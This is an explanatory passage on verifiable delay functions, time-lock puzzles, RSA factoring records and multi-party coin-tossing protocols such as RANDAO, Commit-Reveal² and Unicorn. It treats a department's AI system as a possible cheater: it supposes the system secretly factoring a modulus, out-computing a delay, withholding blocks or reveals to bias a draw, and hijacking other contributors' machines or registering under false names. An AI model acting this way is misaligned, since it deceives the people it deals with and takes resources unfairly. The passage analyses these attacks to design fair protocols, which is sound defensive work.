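The sender of a timed commitment knows the primes and can skip the delay. For some purposes, nobody should be able to skip it. If a long calculation picks a lottery winner, for example, anyone with a shortcut could learn the winner early.

A simple option is to apply a hash function 2<sup>40</sup> times, feeding each output back in. Nobody is known to have a shortcut, but anyone who wants to check the answer has to repeat the whole calculation. A verifiable delay function, or VDF, makes the checking quick. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, define it by three algorithms:

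- **Setup** takes a security level and a number of steps *s*, and produces public parameters.
- **Evaluation** takes an input *x* and produces an output *y* and usually a proof, in about *s* sequential steps.
- **Verification** takes *x*, *y* and the proof, and answers yes or no. Doubling *s* adds only a little to its running time.

The function must be sequential, meaning that even an attacker with many processors has only a negligible chance of finding *y* in noticeably fewer than *s* steps after receiving a random *x*. This must hold even if the attacker has studied the public parameters for a long time beforehand. If a particular VDF guarantees 90% of *s*, an attacker who computes each step at the same speed as everyone else can't finish a ten-hour delay in less than nine hours.

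The output must also be unique, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a wrong *y* that passes verification. Otherwise a party could compute several acceptable outputs and publish the one it liked best. *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) gives the example of a blockchain in which each output sets the challenge for the next block. Without uniqueness, a participant could pick the output that gave it the easiest challenge.

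### Checking 13 days of work in milliseconds

The two best-known VDFs both use repeated squaring but differ in how they prove the result. Suppose the AI system starts with a number *g*, squares it *s* times in succession, and claims that the result is *h*. The department wants to check this without doing the squarings, and neither side knows the primes.

Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, gives a proof that consists of a single number:

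1. The AI system sends *h*.
2. The department picks a large random prime ℓ and sends it.
3. The AI system divides 2<sup>*s*</sup> by ℓ to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *d*, so that 2<sup>*s*</sup> = *q*ℓ + *d*. It sends the proof π = *g*<sup>*q*</sup> modulo *n*.
4. The department works out *d* for itself and accepts if π<sup>ℓ</sup> × *g*<sup>*d*</sup> equals *h* modulo *n*.

An honest proof passes because π<sup>ℓ</sup> × *g*<sup>*d*</sup> equals *g*<sup>*q*ℓ + *d*</sup>, and *q*ℓ + *d* = 2<sup>*s*</sup>. In the small example, ten squarings take 2 to 71. If the department picks ℓ = 7, then 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, and the AI system sends the remainder of 2<sup>146</sup>, which is 31. The department calculates the remainder of 31<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> and also gets 71.

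For 2<sup>40</sup> squarings, the number 2<sup>*s*</sup> has more than a trillion binary digits, but the department never writes it out. It can find *d* in about 40 steps by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after dividing by ℓ each time. With a 128-bit prime, computing the two powers in the last step takes about 400 multiplications, which can be done in less than a millisecond.

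The AI system has to send *h* before it sees ℓ. If it knew ℓ in advance, it could pick any π and calculate a matching *h*. Once it has sent a false *h*, it can pass only by finding an ℓ-th root of a number modulo *n*, which should be infeasible when ℓ is a random prime and the system doesn't know the factors of *n*.

In practice, the two sides usually derive the prime from a hash of the claim, so they don't need to exchange messages. According to the survey by Boneh and colleagues, this version needs primes with about twice as many bits, and implementations that use the shorter ones can be attacked.

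Pietrzak's proof repeatedly cuts the claim in half. Suppose the AI system claims that eight squarings take 2 to 31. It sends the midpoint, 9, which leaves two claims of four squarings each, from 2 to 9 and from 9 to 31. The department combines them using a random number, say 3:

- The new starting number is 2<sup>3</sup> × 9 = 72.
- The new end is 9<sup>3</sup> × 31, which leaves a remainder of 82.

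The one claim left to check is that four successive squarings turn 72 into 82. This is true, and the intermediate values are 124, 196 and 213. The department checks the claim without calculating these values, by asking for a new midpoint and halving the claim again until only one squaring is left, which it can do itself. If the original claim is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too, whatever midpoint the AI system sends, and the last squaring then exposes the error.

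A claim about 2<sup>40</sup> squarings takes 40 halvings. With 100-bit random numbers, a false claim has at most about a one in 10<sup>28</sup> chance of being accepted. The table compares the two proofs for a claim of this size and a 2,048-bit *n*.

| | Wesolowski | Pietrzak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of proof | 256 bytes | About 10 kilobytes |
| Work to check | Two short exponentiations | About 12,000 multiplications |
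| Extra work to make the proof | Up to about 2<sup>40</sup> steps, which several processors can share | About 2<sup>27</sup> steps |
| A false claim requires | Finding roots modulo *n* | Extraordinary luck |

At a microsecond per multiplication, the department could check Pietrzak's proof in about 12 milliseconds, so its greater length is hardly a burden. Pietrzak's proof also protects better against a much stronger party. If the AI system secretly factored *n*, it could skip the delay under either scheme, but with Wesolowski's proof it could also find the roots needed to pass off a false result. In the interactive form of Pietrzak's proof, where the department supplies random numbers, even unlimited computing power does not help the AI system pass off a false result, provided that *n* is a product of suitable primes. When a hash replaces those random numbers, the AI system can search for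 a hash value that lets a false result pass, so the guarantee again depends on how much it can compute.

### Who makes the modulus

A timed commitment can use a modulus that the sender made, because the sender already knows the hidden value, but a VDF cannot use a modulus made by the party computing it. If the AI system made *n*, it could keep the primes and finish a 13-day delay in milliseconds, and the department could not tell from the output.

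A trusted party could choose the primes, publish their product and destroy them. The department could ask the supercomputer centre to do this, but it would have to trust every person and machine that handled the primes. Pietrzak suggests a joint computation instead, in which many participants produce *n* together and none of them learns its factors. The primes stay secret as long as at least one participant is honest, so if the department takes part, it doesn't in principle have to trust any of the others. The makers of the cryptocurrency Zcash held a ceremony of this kind to set up their own public parameters.

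Class groups avoid the need for a secret. A class group is a finite collection of objects with its own kind of multiplication, and a single negative number determines the group. For example, −23 gives a class group with three elements. The shortcut through repeated squaring requires knowing the group's size, much as the shortcut modulo 253 required knowing 220. For a suitable negative number with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find that size, and choosing the number gives no clue to it. The department and the AI system can therefore pick such a number in public and do their squaring in its class group.

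But a class group can contain elements of small order, which turn into 1 after a few multiplications by themselves. According to the survey by Boneh and colleagues, an AI system that found an element of order two could get a false result past Pietrzak's test half the time. The department then has to assume that such elements are hard to find, which it did not need to assume with a properly made *n*. It could also demand a hundred runs of the test at once. The chance of a false result passing would then fall to about 2<sup>−100</sup> whatever the AI system could compute, but the proof would be a hundred times longer and take a hundred times as much work to produce.

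## How delays fail: faster hardware, better algorithms and factoring

A proof from a verifiable delay function can show the department that somebody did a trillion squarings, but not how long they took. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) gives the shortest possible time as *s*/ρ, where *s* is the number of steps and ρ is the most steps per second the other side can do. Cryptography can't determine ρ, so someone has to estimate it from what they know about the other side's hardware.

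Yesmukhanov and Tlessova timed one delay function on an Apple M4 computer, which did about 142,000 steps a second. At that rate, 14.2 million steps take 100 seconds, and an AI system with a machine ten times faster would need ten seconds. They warn that timing an ordinary laptop does not show how fast custom chips, cloud clusters or outside contractors could run the function. The department therefore has to consider every machine the AI system owns or could rent.

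The delay also starts only when the other side learns the input. If the AI system chooses the input itself, it can do the calculation a week early and present the result as new. To prevent this, the input has to include an unpredictable value that nobody knew before a recorded time.

### The maximum speed advantage

Researchers planning a delay function for Ethereum, a large blockchain network, defined A<sub>max</sub> as the largest speed advantage an attacker could have. It is the speed of the attacker's best hardware divided by the speed of the hardware everyone else can get.

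Suppose the department, the AI system and several hospitals each contribute a random number to a draw. They have 10 seconds to submit their numbers, and a delay function then turns these into the result. If the AI system could complete the delay within those 10 seconds, it could work out the result before choosing its own number. If A<sub>max</sub> is 10, the delay has to take more than 10 × 10 = 100 seconds on ordinary hardware. If the AI system were actually 20 times faster, it would finish a 100-second delay in five seconds and have five seconds left to choose its number.

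The common estimate of a tenfold speed advantage comes from the Ethereum plan. In 2018 its researchers roughly estimated that $20–30 million would pay for a chip that stayed within a factor of ten of any private chip's speed for five years. They wanted to give the chips away because the plan needed at least one volunteer to compute and publish each result. Contributions would have arrived over about 17 minutes, so the delay would have lasted ten times as long, or nearly three hours.

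The number was already in doubt a year later, when Boneh and colleagues reported in a 2019 talk that Ethereum would probably use a factor of 100. To guarantee a delay of ten minutes, honest participants would have to compute for 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. A cautious margin is hardest on the slower side, which has to wait the full time.

### A 35-year puzzle that took two months

In 1999 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the time-lock puzzle, made a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings in sequence, which he meant to take about 35 years. A time capsule was to be opened as a reward when someone solved it.

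Bernard Fabrot and a team called Cryptophage each solved the puzzle in the spring of 2019, as Rivest recounts in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished on 15 April after running software on a home computer for three years and three months. Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months, using an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The team included people from the Ethereum Foundation and the chip design company Supranational.

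Fabrot's computer did roughly 780,000 squarings a second and the FPGA about 15 million, about 20 times as many. This is consistent with the estimate of 10, which assumed the public would have a custom chip. But if the department had only a home computer and the AI system had the FPGA, a margin of 10 would have been too small.

Neither group needed a mathematical shortcut. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that the puzzle was solved 15 years earlier than expected. That figure understates the error, because Fabrot did not start until about 16 years after Rivest published the puzzle. Rivest has since made a replacement that should last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

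### Ethereum's chips and the trouble with MinRoot

The Ethereum plan was to fix the speed gap by giving the public better hardware. Supranational's *About VDFs* explains that this matters because a delay function is secure only if an attacker cannot compute it much faster than the general public can. The first version would have used repeated squaring. According to *Minimal VDF randomness beacon*, the company Ligero was developing a joint computation to produce the modulus.

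The project later turned to a design called MinRoot, which repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a public prime. Taking a root is slow, but anyone can check the result quickly by multiplying. MinRoot uses no secret primes, so it needs no ceremony to create them. Supranational designed a chip for it. In 2023, cryptographers reported that parallel computation could speed MinRoot up. Ethereum has not adopted a delay function and still gets its random numbers from a method called RANDAO.

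*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) examines MinRoot and two similar designs, Sloth++ and VeeDo. The designers of all three had assumed that raising a number to a large power takes at least one sequential multiplication for each binary digit of the exponent. The paper shows that many processors working together can do it in fewer sequential steps.

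The result assumes massively parallel computation, and a real machine would lose some of the speedup moving data between processors. But a delay function is supposed to stay secure however many processors the attacker has, so all three designs fail to provide the security their designers promised. The result does not cover repeated squaring with secret primes or in class groups.

A newer proposal, *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026), is designed to make custom chips less useful. Each step has to fetch data from unpredictable places in a computer's memory, and each address depends on the data fetched before it. Each fetch takes 40 to 50 nanoseconds and the arithmetic only about three, so a chip with faster arithmetic gains little. Graphics processors (GPUs) were 14 to 19 times slower than a consumer computer's main processor at this task. Condrey estimates that a custom chip would be at most about twice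 as fast.

With an A<sub>max</sub> of 2, the delay in the earlier draw could shrink from 100 seconds to 20. But the proof is about eight megabytes, and Condrey has designed a more compact version but not yet built it for practical use. The limit also depends on memory staying slow, so a party with much faster memory would exceed it.

### Whether buying speed would pay

The department could also ask whether it would be worth the AI system's while to buy a faster machine. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, model an attacker that computes δ times as fast as honest parties, pays *c* dollars for each second of machine time, and gains *V* dollars if it learns the result first. If the delay takes honest parties *T* seconds, the attacker needs *T*/δ seconds and pays *cT*/δ. In the simplest version of the model, the attack is unprofitable exactly when

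*T* ≥ (δ/*c*) × E[*V*],

where E[*V*] is the average gain. If the gain changes over time, an attacker that finds it worthwhile to compute at one level of gain will also do so at any higher level. A delay that is safe on an average day may therefore fail on a day with unusually large stakes.

Most of the case studies concern blockchains, where a participant who knows the random result early can profit, for example by choosing the order of other people's transactions. The table gives the delay each case would need.

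| Case | Speed-up δ | Machine cost per second | Gain | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical round | 3 | $0.05 | $10 | 10 minutes |
| Busy network | 3 | $0.05 | $50 | 50 minutes |
| Very busy network | 3 | $0.05 | $100 | 100 minutes |
| Median Ethereum block, 2023 | 2.5 | $0.00046 | $50 | 3.1 days |
| Top 1% of Ethereum blocks | 2.5 | $0.00046 | $10,000 | 629 days |

Delays of two to five seconds, Shang and Chen's example of a blockchain proposal, are far too short. At the prices in the first row, beating a five-second delay costs about eight cents and earns $10. Ethereum could not use a three-day delay either, because it adds a block every 12 seconds.

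The speed-ups may be too low. Shang and Chen estimate that an FPGA is 2.5 times as fast as a well-programmed ordinary processor, but the two LCS35 solutions differed in speed by a factor of about 20. With a 20-fold speed-up, the median Ethereum block would need a delay of 25 days.

On the other hand, in the model the attacker receives its full gain if it finishes at any time before the honest parties. This suits a gambler who can bet until the result is public, but it is too pessimistic for a draw in which contributions have already closed. In the 100-second draw, an AI system ten times faster than the department would know the result 90 seconds early. It could no longer change who gets the supercomputer, but it could use the time to book another machine before the price went up.

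Some of the extensions are less convincing. Shang and Chen argue that an attacker who can try many inputs requires a longer delay. But in their example, the formula requires 600 seconds for one input and only about 140 for 1,024, because the machine costs grow faster than the gain. Even if the attacker chooses the best number of inputs for itself, the delay has to rise by only about 6%. They also conclude that a coalition of ten attackers requires a delay ten times as long, but they compare one member's share of the cost with the whole group's gain.

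The basic formula still shows how little computing costs compared with what may be at stake. If the month on the supercomputer is worth $1 million to the AI system, the prices in the first row imply a delay of 60 million seconds, or nearly two years. The department can't make cheating unprofitable with a delay of any practical length. It has to close contributions early enough that even a very fast machine can't finish in time, or lower the stakes, as Shang and Chen suggest for public draws. If several lotteries use the same random result, the stakes include the gains from all of them.

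### Factoring the modulus

Factoring the modulus removes the delay. Many machines can share the work of factoring, so a party with a warehouse of ordinary computers may get past a delay that extra machines were not meant to shorten. A public delay function also keeps the same modulus for years, which gives an attacker a long time to work on factoring it, and one success defeats every delay that uses that modulus.

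A security company published the RSA numbers, each the product of two large primes, as factoring challenges. RSA encryption relies on similar numbers. In 2020 a team factored an RSA number with 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the work at about 2,700 years on a single processor core. The team finished in a few months by spreading the work over tens of thousands of machines.

That record stood until September 2026, when it fell twice in 16 days:

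- On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced that he had factored an 862-bit number, as *New RSA number factored* reports. He had help from the company's AI coding agent, Devin.
- On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Weis (2026) gives both primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can multiply them to check.

Factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The agents adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and did not use a new mathematical method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, also lists an 895-bit number factored this year. On 1 December, it still listed 896 bits as the record.

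The same website estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit one by the best public method, so a million GPUs would need about a million years. By the usual formula for that method, a 1024-bit number is only about 30 times harder than the 896-bit one. Factoring it would take about 900 GPU-years, or roughly a month on 10,000 GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that have data centres full of GPUs. The department should therefore refuse any delay that uses a 1024-bit modulus. A 2048-bit modulus is safe from this kind of engineering, but perhaps not from a better algorithm.

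### Methods that only one side knows

AI systems have now found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found flaws in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government but have not published their methods or named the affected systems. They plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

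On 2 December the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, was more alarmed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him advising people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected.

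Prince's advice does not show that anyone can factor a 2048-bit number. But if the weakness in RSA is a faster way to factor, it would also weaken delays based on repeated squaring with an RSA modulus, and the figure of 35 billion would no longer apply. Class groups have no modulus to factor, but their delays would fail if someone could compute the size of the group. The public cannot tell whether the new methods help with that. The department is therefore worse off than when it was estimating hardware speeds, because a laboratory's AI system might have a method that nobody has published.

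The replacement standards cover encryption and signatures, so they would help with exchanging contracts, but they do not include a delay function. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm, found by AI, for problems related to some of the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the algorithm needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The group expects the algorithm to improve but still recommends the new standards, preferably at their highest security level and in systems that can switch methods quickly.

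In a two-party toss, the department can avoid much of this risk by having the AI system make the timed commitment, because a secret factoring method gives the system no advantage against its own modulus.

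## Coins with many contributors

In a coin toss between two parties with no computing limits, one of them can force the result. With more contributors, each cheater has a smaller share of the influence, so the coin can stay close to fair however much the cheaters can compute, as long as enough contributors are honest.

Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced the standard model for such tosses in 1985. Dodis (2006), in *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*, surveys the work that followed. In the full-information model:

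- All contributors speak on one public channel, and everyone can see who sent each message.
- The cheaters have unlimited computing power and act together.
- In each round, the cheaters read every honest message before they send their own.

Commitments are no use here, since the cheaters have no computing limit. The guarantees depend only on how many contributors cheat.

Suppose the supercomputer centre asks its 10,000 users to toss the coin for the department and the AI system. If each user announces a random bit and the result is the exclusive-or of all the bits, one cheater who speaks last can choose the result. A majority vote is much harder to control. When everyone votes at random, the number of 1s averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If 100 cheaters always vote 1, the average rises by 50, or one standard deviation, and 1 wins about 84% of the time.

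| Cheaters among 10,000 voters | Chance that their side wins |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

So 1% of the users can spoil the toss. In general, a majority vote among *n* contributors withstands on the order of √*n* cheaters.

Other protocols can withstand far more cheaters, but none can withstand cheating by half the contributors. Two equal groups of contributors can be treated as two parties, so by the two-party argument, either one group can force a 0 or the other can force a 1. When fewer than half cheat, the best protocols keep the bias roughly proportional to the cheaters' share. They cannot remove it, because in any protocol some group of *b* of the *n* contributors can raise the probability of a result from *p* to at least *p*<sup>1−*b*/*n*</sup>. For a fair coin and 1,000 cheaters among 10,000 users, this is 0.5<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 0.536.

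### The lightest bin

Many of these protocols elect a leader, who then tosses the coin alone. The toss is fair if the leader is honest, so the difficulty is to keep the cheaters from electing one of their own. In 1999 Uriel Feige found a simple way to do this, called the lightest-bin protocol:

1. Every remaining contributor announces a bit. Honest contributors pick theirs at random.
2. Those who announced the less common bit stay in, and the others drop out.
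3. The contributors repeat this until only one is left.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 users are cheaters. The 9,000 honest users split into two groups of about 4,500. If all the cheaters announce 0, that group has about 5,500 members and drops out, which eliminates every cheater. The cheaters do best by splitting evenly, which leaves 500 of them among 5,000 users, so their share is still 10%. They can gain a little when the honest users split unevenly. If 4,450 honest users announce 0 and 4,550 announce 1, 550 cheaters can join the smaller group and raise their share to 11%.

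Uneven splits matter more as the group shrinks, so the last few rounds are the most dangerous. In *Lecture 6*, Harvey (2015) roughly estimates that the protocol elects an honest leader about 25% of the time when 10% of the contributors are malicious. A random draw would elect one 90% of the time, but nobody can be trusted to make the draw. According to Dodis, more complicated protocols reduce the chance of a dishonest leader to a constant multiple of the malicious contributors' share.

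The contributors can also stop early and keep a committee, which then runs a slower protocol. To get a committee of at most *n*′ members in one round, each contributor picks one of about *n*/*n*′ bins, and the members of the lightest bin form the committee. *MPC for Tech Giants (GMPC)* (2022) gives a bound on the chance that the cheaters' share rises from α to α′ or more:

(*n*/*n*′) × e<sup>−(α′−α)²*n*′/(2(1−α))</sup>

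If the 10,000 users pick among ten bins, the chance that 1,000 cheaters end up with 30% of the committee is at most about two in a billion.

Using many bins also reduces the number of rounds. Halving 10,000 users down to one takes about 13 rounds, but the fastest versions take only log\* *n* rounds plus a constant, where log\* *n* is the number of times you take the base-2 logarithm of *n* to reach 1 or less. For 10,000 it is 4. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues proved in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) that this is close to the best possible. If each contributor sends one bit per round, any protocol that withstands a fixed share of cheaters needs at least log\* *n* rounds minus a constant.

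If each contributor sends only a single bit in one round, a group on the order of *n*/log *n* cheaters can always control the result. The best known protocol withstands about *n*/(log *n*)² cheaters. Ignoring constants, that is better than a majority vote only with more than about 65,000 contributors, so a majority vote would serve the centre's 10,000 users at least as well.

### Cheaters recruited during the toss

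The lightest-bin protocol assumes that the cheaters are the same people from start to finish. An opponent that can bribe contributors or break into their computers during the toss can wait until the protocol elects a leader, then corrupt that leader. A majority vote avoids this weakness because all voters have equal influence.

Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol does much better than a majority vote against an opponent who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol runs. Dodis suspected the opposite, and hoped that many rounds with a changing order of speakers would spread influence more thinly. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020) proved the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*. They showed that in any protocol, with any number of rounds and messages of any length, such an opponent can make one of the two results almost certain by corrupting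 about √*n* contributors, ignoring factors that grow like powers of log *n*.

The attacker tracks the expected result as the messages come in. Before each message, it works out how much that message is likely to move the expected result, and it corrupts the sender more often when the likely movement is larger. Even when it corrupts a sender, it only makes helpful messages somewhat more likely, so the conversation still looks much like an honest one.

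The attacker may be able to force one result but not the other. Suppose each contributor announces 0 with probability 1/*n*, and the result is 1 only if nobody announces 0. If every contributor is honest, the result is 1 about 37% of the time. One cheater can force a 0, but even if half the contributors cheat, they cannot raise the chance of a 1 above about 61%.

This matters for the department because an AI system that is good at breaking into computers could use its computing power to take over other contributors' machines and gain their votes. It could also register under many names. A guarantee based on the number of honest contributors therefore depends on how well the centre controls who takes part and how well the contributors protect their machines.

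### How Ethereum draws its proposers

Ethereum runs a toss with many contributors every few minutes. The network divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long, and in each slot one participant, the proposer, may add a block and collect a reward. Participants lock up a deposit, called a stake, and their chance of becoming a proposer is proportional to it. The random value that selects the proposers comes from RANDAO, which Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, describe as follows:

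1. The proposer of each block signs the number of the current epoch with its private key.
2. The network hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running RANDAO value by exclusive-or.
3. If the proposer publishes no block, the value stays as it was.
4. The value at the end of an epoch selects the 32 proposers for the epoch after next.

When contributions are combined by exclusive-or, the last contributor can normally choose the result. RANDAO limits this because each key has only one valid signature for a given epoch, so a proposer cannot change its contribution and can only decide whether to publish its block.

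That is still a choice, and it matters most at the end of an epoch. Suppose one participant holds the last two slots. Once the third-to-last slot has passed, the participant can calculate every possible final value for the epoch. In the example below, the running value is 0110, and the participant's two hashes are 1010 and 0011. Real values have 256 bits, and the numbers of future slots are made up.

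| Blocks published | Final value | Slots won in the later epoch | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1111 | 5 | 7 |
| Only the first | 1100 | 9 | 10 |
| Only the second | 0101 | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 0110 | 7 | 7 |

The participant does best to publish the first block and withhold the second. It gives up one reward and gets four more slots than if it published both. If it held the last *k* slots, it could choose among 2<sup>*k*</sup> values, because it can publish or withhold each block independently.

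The best strategy also looks further ahead, since some values would also give the participant the last slots of the later epoch. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated that for a participant with 20% of the stake, holding the last slot is worth 0.90 extra blocks in the long run, and holding the last two is worth 1.66. The average gain is modest because the participant rarely holds many of the last slots. The table shows the largest share of blocks that a participant could propose if everyone else were honest.

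| Share of stake | Share of blocks | Gain over honest play |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 42.624% | 6.6% |

There is no sign that anyone does this. If someone did, proposers would miss more slots at the end of each epoch. Alpturer and Weinberg checked about 125,000 epochs and found an average miss rate of 0.95%, with no noticeable rise in the last slots. Proposers missed the first three slots more often, probably because they had less time to prepare.

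A faster computer barely helps a participant manipulate RANDAO, since comparing four values takes almost no work. But the calculations hold only if nobody can predict an honest proposer's signature. Those signatures rely on elliptic curves, so a participant with a secret method for recovering private keys could know the other contributions in advance.

### When more than block rewards are at stake

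The gains are much larger for someone who cares about a single result. Suppose the department and the AI system agree that the last bit of RANDAO's value at the end of a certain epoch will decide who gets the supercomputer. If the AI system holds the last slot, it can choose between two values. It wins unless both are unfavourable, so its chance of winning is 75%. With the last two slots, its chance is about 94%.

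An AI system with 1% of the stake would rarely hold the last slots, and its overall chance of getting the result it wanted would be about 50.3%. With 20% of the stake, its chance would be about 56%. Ethereum selects proposers one full epoch in advance, so the two sides should choose the epoch well ahead of time. Otherwise, the AI system could suggest an epoch in which it holds the last slots. Even proposers with no interest in the supercomputer might not be neutral. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) found in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* that proposers could sell their influence over the result.

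Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, look at rewards within Ethereum that vary from block to block. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is what a proposer can earn by choosing and ordering the transactions in its block. They consider these cases:

- **Rollover.** If a proposer misses a slot, 40% of its reward passes to the next block. Withholding a block then costs less if the same participant also proposes the next one.
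- **Smooth growth.** A run of *k* blocks in a row pays *k*√*k* instead of *k*.
- **Threshold.** A run of five or more blocks pays a bonus worth ten blocks, for example because the proposer controls the network long enough to manipulate a published price.

A participant with 30% of the stake gains 4.8% over honest play with equal rewards, about 5% with rollover, and about 10% with the threshold bonus. For a participant with 15% of the stake, smooth growth raises the gain from 2.7% to 3.2%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of present rewards. Alpturer and colleagues note that runs of blocks on Ethereum yield little systematic profit today.

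Longer epochs reduced the gain in every case studied, but did not remove it. The gain probably shrinks because luck evens out over more slots, so the best of several draws is not much better than an average one.

Penalties can make honesty the best strategy. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch. The fine is highest for the last slot and grows when a participant misses several. If the basic fine is κ, a participant pays 1.125κ for missing only the last slot, 2.34κ for missing the last two, and 9κ for missing all eight. The basic fine must be higher to deter participants who have more stake or can earn more from runs of blocks.

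The fine is fairly small for honest participants, who miss 1–2% of their slots by accident. If accidents are equally likely in all 32 slots, the average fine per accident is about 0.16κ, compared with κ under a flat fine. But Ethereum would set κ according to what a proposer can earn from blocks, and a fine of that size would not deter an AI system that stands to win $1 million worth of computing time.

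### Changing who speaks last

Commitments have a similar weakness in groups. Suppose the department, the AI system and eight hospitals each commit to a random number, then reveal the numbers and combine them. Like the committer in Blum's toss, the last party to reveal can refuse if it dislikes the result. *Bicorn*, by Choi, Arun and colleagues, calls this a last-revealer attack.

Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, make it harder to be last by drawing the order at random:

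1. Each contributor picks a secret, hashes it, hashes the result again and publishes the second hash.
2. Each contributor reveals its first hash. Together, these hashes determine a random order.
3. The contributors reveal their secrets in that order, and a hash of all the secrets is the result.

With ten contributors, an AI system that could otherwise always go last does so about one time in ten. If the group repeats the toss whenever someone refuses to reveal, the AI system's chance of winning falls from 75% to about 52.5%. But an AI system that controls five of the ten contributors still goes last half the time. Contributors also put down deposits to discourage quitting. Lee and Gee leave formal security proofs and an analysis of these incentives to future work.

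### Mixing first and waiting for the answer

A delay function can remove the last revealer's advantage altogether. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) proposed a method called Unicorn, which works like the earlier 100-second draw. Everyone publishes a random number before a deadline, and a slow function turns the combined numbers into the result, so nobody has anything left to reveal.

Unicorn needs only one honest contributor, however many others cheat. This is a much better guarantee than is possible in the full-information model. The department can provide the honest contribution itself, but it has to make sure that the group includes its number. *Cornucopia*, by Christ, Choi and Bonneau, extends Unicorn so that many contributors can each check efficiently that their own numbers are included.

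The drawback is that somebody has to compute the delay every time. Choi and colleagues designed Bicorn to avoid this when everyone cooperates. It uses timed commitments, which anyone can force open by repeated squaring. As in the earlier example, squaring 2 ten times modulo 253 gives 71, and everyone knows both numbers beforehand. Suppose there are three contributors:

1. The department picks 3, a hospital picks 1 and the AI system picks 4. They publish 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
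2. After the deadline, they reveal the numbers they picked, which add up to 8. The result is the remainder of 71<sup>8</sup>, which is 26.
3. If the AI system refuses to reveal its number, the others multiply the published values. The product is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. Squaring 3 ten times also gives 26.

As in the two-party timed toss, refusing only delays the result, and one slow calculation is enough even if several contributors refuse.

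This simple version is not secure, because the last contributor could publish a value that cancels out all the others. Choi and colleagues offer three ways to prevent this. Each contributor can prove that it knows the number behind its published value, each can publish a hash of that value in an earlier round, or the group can raise each value to an unpredictable power that depends on all the values. On Ethereum, Bicorn costs each user three to eight times as much as an ordinary commit-and-reveal protocol.

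Unicorn and Bicorn assume that no contributor can complete the delay before the deadline, so a much faster contributor could defeat them. In Unicorn, an AI system with time to test ten numbers before the deadline could publish the best one and win a coin toss 99.9% of the time. In most versions of Bicorn, it could do much the same by forcing open the other commitments. In the version with the extra round of hashes, the AI system has to fix its value before it sees anyone else's. It could then only choose whether to stay in or drop out, which would give it about a 75% chance of winning. If the department is unsure how fast the AI system is, that version seems safest.

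Commit-Reveal² does not rely on a delay, so extra speed does not help the AI system unless it can reverse the hashes. The department may therefore have to choose between Commit-Reveal², which leaves some bias, and a delay-based method, which leaves almost none but fails if the AI system is fast enough.

Other designs avoid delays by letting a large enough group of contributors recover any number that someone withholds, and the public randomness service drand uses a related method. But a dishonest group of that size could also learn the result early, so these designs usually require an honest majority. Choi warns that this assumption has failed in practice, as in the 2022 hack of the Ronin network, in which thieves took $625 million.

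## Public randomness services

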